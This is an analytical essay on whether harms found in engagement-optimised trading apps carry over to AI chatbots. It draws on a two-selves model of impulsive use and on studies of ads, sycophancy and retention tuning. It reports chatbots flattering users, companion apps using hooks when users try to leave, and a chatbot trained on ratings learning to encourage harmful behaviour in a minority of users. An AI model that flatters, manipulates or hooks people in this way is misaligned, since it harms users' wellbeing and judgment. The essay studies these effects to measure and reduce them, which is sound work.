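None of the studies of chatbot users compared a chatbot trained for engagement with a neutral one and then followed people's lives for a year. Trading apps have better records, but a finding about them carries over only if its cause is also present in chatbots. A list of twenty stocks influences what people buy because they can't compare thousands of companies. They can't compare thousands of hotels either, so a chatbot's short list could influence their bookings in the same way. A crowd that rushes into a small stock loses money because its own orders push up the price. Most questions people ask a chatbot don't involve a price, so that finding mostly doesn't carry over.

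A model of social media helps answer the more general question of when extra use of a product leaves people worse off.

### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, which value content differently. The paper treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The user sees a series of items, such as posts or videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user continues to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

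The model needs four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while it still wants more
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the researchers call "moreishness"
- W is the value of what the user could have done instead in the time one item takes

The average number of items in a session, T, and the session's average value to the reflective self, S, are then

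T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both equations, the first term covers the items the reflective self wanted. The second covers the extra items the user stays for on impulse, which add no value and each subtract W.

In a chatbot, each reply corresponds to an item. Suppose someone asks for advice about a quarrel with their sister. Each useful reply is worth 2 to them, the time it takes is worth 1, and q is 0.8, so they want five replies on average. The company then makes it harder to stop after each reply, perhaps by ending each one with a teasing question.

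| Chance that a reply hooks the user (p) | Average replies read | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Use doubles while the value of the conversation falls to zero. If p rises any further, the value becomes negative and the reflective self stops visiting, so use drops from ten replies to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey".

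The company can't detect the problem from conversation length. If it had made the advice richer instead of adding hooks, raising q to 0.875, people would also have read eight replies on average, but the conversation would have been worth 8 to them rather than 2.

People can also use a product more and benefit less without acting impulsively. An assistant might spread its advice over ten replies worth 1.2 each, making the conversation twice as long but worth 2 instead of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, whenever the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish or takes longer to satisfy people while giving them less value per item. If nothing is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, a company that maximizes engagement will serve its users nearly as well as one that maximizes value.

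### Four conditions for harm

The model implies two conditions: users must misjudge value in the moment, which is what a high p means, and the provider must adjust the product in response to use.

A third condition comes from relaxing the model's assumption that people know what a visit is worth on average. Under that assumption, they stay away when a visit is worth less than nothing, so they can't end up worse off than if the product didn't exist. They lose that protection if the harm is slow or hard to notice. With p at 0.9, someone who didn't realize the visits were harming them would read 14 replies and come away with a value of −4.

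The fourth condition, that revenue rises with use, isn't necessary in the model, where the company wants its users to be happy but mistakes long sessions for satisfaction. However, a company that earns more from long sessions has less reason to correct this mistake once it discovers it.

Trading apps can meet all four conditions. Chatbots differ from one another, and the biggest difference is in revenue.

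**Revenue.** On ChatGPT's more expensive plans, an extra message earns nothing directly. OpenAI's *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026) says ads appear only on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Free users can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year in August, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after a jump on Cyber Monday. The incentive to encourage extra messages is growing fast, but it is still small for each person. Even the highest figure is only about $3 a year per weekly user, compared with the $111 Robinhood earns from the average customer's transactions.

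Ads can also give a chatbot company a reason to improve its answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a chatbot company without competitors that sets the quality of answers, the amount of advertising and the price of each plan. Better answers make the ads more valuable, because a chatbot that understands what someone needs can show them relevant ads. But the ads make the answers less useful. In some cases, a moderate limit on ads is better for consumers as a whole than either no limit or a ban, because ads help pay for the service. The model assumes people know what each plan is worth to them, so it can't show what happens when they misjudge that.

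Competition may weaken the incentive further. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) presents a model in which stronger rivals give an AI search service more reason to offer free users answers without ads, in the hope that they will subscribe.

Some companion apps are much more like trading apps. Rauh and colleagues found that HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad every time the user opened a chat and suggested similar characters every time the user closed a chat.

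**Misjudged value.** In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly chatbots improved people's mood after a conversation more than cold ones did, by 2.5 points out of 100. That advantage shrank over the month, and people's emotional health was no better at the end. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective. But people who talked to friendly chatbots found them more engaging and no more helpful, so a company would be harder to mislead if it asked users about helpfulness instead of counting hearts.

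Whether a chatbot's harm is **slow or noisy** depends on the task. If a chatbot writes a program that doesn't run, the user finds out within seconds. If it gives bad advice about the user's sister, the damage may take months to appear, and the user never learns how better advice would have turned out. Trading losses are noisy too, but brokers at least send their customers statements. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimized for well-being, notes that developers train on judgments of single sessions and rarely measure anything longer.

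**Adjusting to use.** *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company adjusted a live chatbot based on how people used it. Most of the researchers work at Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash. They trained a model to predict how users would react to a reply, including whether they would come back, and used a weighted mix of 26 predictions to train a new version of Ash. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, the new version raised the share of users who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points. Its users also expressed more insight and more positive feelings. The researchers did not measure symptoms, because questionnaires burden users and many people drop out, whereas software records return visits automatically.

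Before the live test, the researchers tried simpler targets on simulated users. A version that aimed only to make users agree with it raised the predicted return rate by 1.47 points, almost as much as the 1.54 points from the full mix. The simulated users then wrote shorter messages and mentioned less distress, which the researchers interpret as people confiding less, not feeling better. They trust the simulation to rank the versions but not to measure how much they differ. Even so, a company that cared only about return visits would have had little reason to aim for anything beyond agreement.

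Companies are also getting better at optimizing for the long term. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest trained its recommendation system on signals of deeper and more lasting use. In live tests this increased engagement and retention, and Pinterest now uses the method in several parts of its product. OpenAI's advertising principles, reprinted in Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI*, include the promise "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", but that promise doesn't mention return visits, which the company tracks.

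### Six findings

| Finding from trading apps | Does it carry over to chatbots? |
|---|---|
| Display steers choice | Yes, when people know little about the options |
| Prompts raise activity quickly | Yes, but the extra activity usually costs less |
| Worthless rewards work | In part, mainly in companion apps |
| Self-selection explains much of the raw gap | Yes, but not the exact share |
| Harm concentrates in few users and risky products | In part |
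| Herding moves prices against the herd | No, unless users compete for something scarce |

**Display.** A chatbot narrows people's choices even more than the Top Movers list did. Someone who asks for a hotel in Lisbon may get three names, and will probably book one of them. They could ask for more, but may not think to. The effect should be weaker when people already have a view, and eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot hardly changed voters' opinions.

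Suggested follow-up questions are also a kind of list. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to a menu of options, any of which might hook the impulsive self. If each of d options has a chance p of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^d.

If each suggestion has a 10 percent chance of hooking the user, three suggestions hook the user 27 percent of the time and ten do so 65 percent of the time. More suggestions also give the reflective self a better choice, so the ideal number isn't always small. But a company that chooses the number by measuring engagement will tend to show too many.

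CFD customers often responded to a broker's message within an hour or two. Companion-app users respond even faster when the app answers their goodbye by hinting that there is more to say. Both prompts work because they arrive when someone is about to do something else, and responding takes only a tap or a few words. None of the chatbot studies randomly assigned notifications, but it would be surprising if notifications had no effect.

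A trade costs the spread and puts money at risk, while an extra chatbot message usually takes a few seconds. The trading results are a reason to expect that prompting users will make them use chatbots more, but they don't show how much harm the extra use does.

**Rewards.** Points worth a few cents increased trading in two experiments. Some companion apps offer similar rewards, and people who like collecting points on one app probably like it on another. But the trading results varied too much to show how much rewards would affect chatbot use, and one leaderboard reduced trading.

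An assistant like ChatGPT can reward users with praise instead of points. Praise costs the company nothing, and people prefer chatbots that give it. Unlike confetti, though, praise can also change what people believe about their own behavior, so the experiments on flattery are a much better guide to the effects of praise than the experiments on badges.

When researchers compared gamified and plain trading platforms, 70 percent of the difference in trading came from self-selection, because different kinds of people preferred each platform. That figure applies only to the trading experiment, but self-selection could also affect comparisons of chatbot users. People who used ChatGPT most ended a month lonelier. However, when researchers randomly gave people a friendlier chatbot, their social health didn't change.

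Self-selection is also harder to remove from studies of chatbots. Everyone who earns a badge sees the same badge, but a chatbot's reply depends on what the user writes, so a distressed person and a cheerful one get different replies from the same version. Comparing people who received flattering replies with people who didn't therefore partly compares what they wrote. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot, but that measures the effect of the whole version, not of any particular reply.

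On British trading apps with many engagement features, a small minority of customers showed several signs of problem gambling, and they had very large shortfalls. Gathergood and colleagues found that 38 percent of customers whose app offered both CFDs and cryptocurrencies held at least 90 percent of their portfolio in these risky products.

Chatbots may also do most of their harm to a minority. When researchers trained a chatbot on simulated users' ratings, it learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2 percent of users who rewarded it for doing so, and to behave well with the rest. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendliness alone produced the pattern linked to dependency in one extra person in 23. Friendliness combined with personal rather than political topics produced it in one extra person in 11. Before the trial, only 4 percent of participants used AI daily for companionship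 or emotional support, the riskiest kind of use.

### What could stand in for risky products

People who trade CFDs lose money on average, the trades are leveraged, and the broker may have an incentive to promote them. No use of a chatbot has all three features, but some uses have one or two.

Dependence is the chatbot harm that most closely matches the broker's incentive, at least in companion apps, where attached users may pay for extras. But dependence develops through use, while a CFD is a product people choose, so dependence is more like the warning signs in the British accounts, such as regular trading at night. Using a friendly chatbot for a month also didn't worsen people's health on average, whereas people trading CFDs lost money on average.

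Questions about medical and financial decisions are a better match for leverage, because a single reply can greatly affect someone's life. The person who wants to quit their job to sell candles is again an example. If flattery led one in 500 people with such a question to quit when they would otherwise have stayed, and each of them lost $20,000, the average loss would be $40 per question, compared with perhaps a few cents for an ordinary share trade, although 499 of the 500 would lose nothing.

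Asking a chatbot a high-stakes question isn't a bad bet in itself. Good medical advice can help as much as bad advice hurts, and the company may earn nothing extra from giving either. OpenAI says its ads can't appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and mental health. The trading evidence applies directly only when a chatbot leads someone to buy the same risky products, because a person who takes up options trading on a chatbot's advice faces the same odds as one who responds to a trading app's alert.

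### When everyone gets the same answer

Millions of people ask the same few chatbots for advice. Whether this harms them the way herding harms traders depends on whether they are competing for something scarce. A million people can use the same soup recipe without affecting one another, but a quiet beach gets crowded if ten thousand people are told to go there. The same problem arises with apartments, job openings and shares in small companies, and AI agents that trade could produce real herding episodes.

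In a herding episode, every extra buyer makes the loss larger for the others. For most other questions, the risk is that many people make the same mistake without adding to each other's losses. If a chatbot gives everyone the wrong deadline for a tax form, for example, each person pays the same penalty whether a hundred people or a million made the mistake.

One danger of shared mistakes is that a friend who used the same chatbot can't catch the error. But shared mistakes are easier to fix than scattered ones because the company can correct the answer for everyone at once.

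### A product that answers back

Everyone who gets an alert about a 5 percent price move gets the same kind of message. A chatbot can find out what worries a particular person and answer their objections, so it could be much more influential. In the basic income study, one open conversation shifted many voters' views.

The same ability can protect people. Unlike a list of stocks, a chatbot can ask whether a customer will need the money next year, and it can tell the candle seller how many candles they would have to sell to replace a salary. It could also reduce the main problem in the two-selves model, which is that the company sees how much people use the product but not what they get from it, by asking what someone came for and whether they got it. The answer may be unreliable, though, if the impulsive self is still enjoying the conversation.

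The main weakness of the comparison with trading is that chatbots also do useful work. Once someone has a sensible portfolio, most further trades cost money and gain nothing on average. But a programmer who sends a chatbot a hundred messages may have finished a day's work. In the model, that is a long session with high value and few hooks, where engagement is a good guide to welfare. A 10 percent rise in messages is therefore weaker evidence of harm than a 10 percent rise in trading, and could easily mean that users are better off.

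Finally, a chatbot user can write "stop asking me questions" and see the result in the next reply. With most recommendation systems, people can object only by using them less, and *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) works out how much less. One of its examples is a person who wants calm music while working but doesn't turn off other music once it starts. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose lively music keeps this person listening for ten songs and calm music for four. If they always accept calm music, a system that maximizes listening will keep offering lively music unless they refuse it more than 60 percent of the time.

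This is a real advantage, but it has limits. The user has to be thinking reflectively for long enough to write the instruction. The instruction may not affect the app's notifications or daily rewards, and many people won't want to give it. When researchers let people choose among three unlabeled chatbots, more than half picked the flattering one.

### Why the money estimate can't be converted

The middle estimate was that Robinhood's design costs its customers $9 each a year in options losses. That figure can't be applied to chatbots, because it depends on the price of options, the number of contracts people trade and the average loss on each, and none of these has an equivalent in a conversation. Multiplying it by a billion chatbot users to get $9 billion would therefore be meaningless.

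The formula behind the estimate, H = A × c × ℓ − B, also applies to chatbots. Companies know A, the amount of activity, and a few experiments provide rough estimates of c, the share of that activity caused by the design. For example, one of Chai's reward models made conversations 23.6 percent longer, so it caused about 19 percent of their resulting length.

ℓ, the loss per unit, and B, the benefit of the design, are hard to estimate. Researchers have measured small losses in willingness to repair a quarrel and in satisfaction with friends, but nobody has a way to convert those scales to dollars. B could be much larger than in trading, but it is easy to overstate. If a chatbot saves someone an hour a month and their time is worth $15 an hour, it is worth $180 a year to them. But a version not tuned for engagement might save them the same hour, and then none of the $180 would count toward B.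 Without measurements of both ℓ and B, we can't be sure whether H is positive or negative.

### The measurements that would permit an estimate

Wasted time would be the easiest loss to measure. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they meant to use a product and comparing their answers with how long they actually used it. In the quarrel example, the person wanted five replies but read eight, the last three on impulse, so p/(1 − p) is 3 and p is 0.75. If each reply takes a minute and the person's time is worth $12 an hour, the three extra replies cost 60 cents.

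Companies could check the result against their own records. If many people leave as soon as a break reminder appears, they were probably staying on impulse. ChatGPT already shows such reminders, so OpenAI may have the data. Another warning sign is a change that makes sessions longer while fewer people visit. But companies shouldn't make regretted time a target in itself, because it also falls when they lose users.

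The harm from bad advice is harder to measure, because researchers would have to find out what people did with it. A company could randomly assign users to versions of the same model that gave different weights to engagement for several months, then ask later about the decisions they had discussed. Self-reports wouldn't be enough to measure serious financial harm, but if users agreed, researchers could link chat records to credit files, as Gathergood and colleagues did with trading records, and see whether people with the engagement-tuned version missed more debt payments.

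The trial would have to be very large to detect rare harm. Suppose 10 in 10,000 people suffer serious harm with the neutral version and 12 in 10,000 with the tuned one. Researchers would need about 430,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No university could easily arrange a trial that large, but each group would be less than a tenth of a percent of ChatGPT's weekly users.

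Researchers could put a dollar value on effects such as loneliness or a damaged friendship by showing people what each version does and asking how much money they would want for switching to the neutral one. They would have to actually pay people, so that people took the question seriously, and ask again after a month. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the cold chatbots more engaging as the weeks passed, so people asked on the first day might want more money than they would need to make up for switching.
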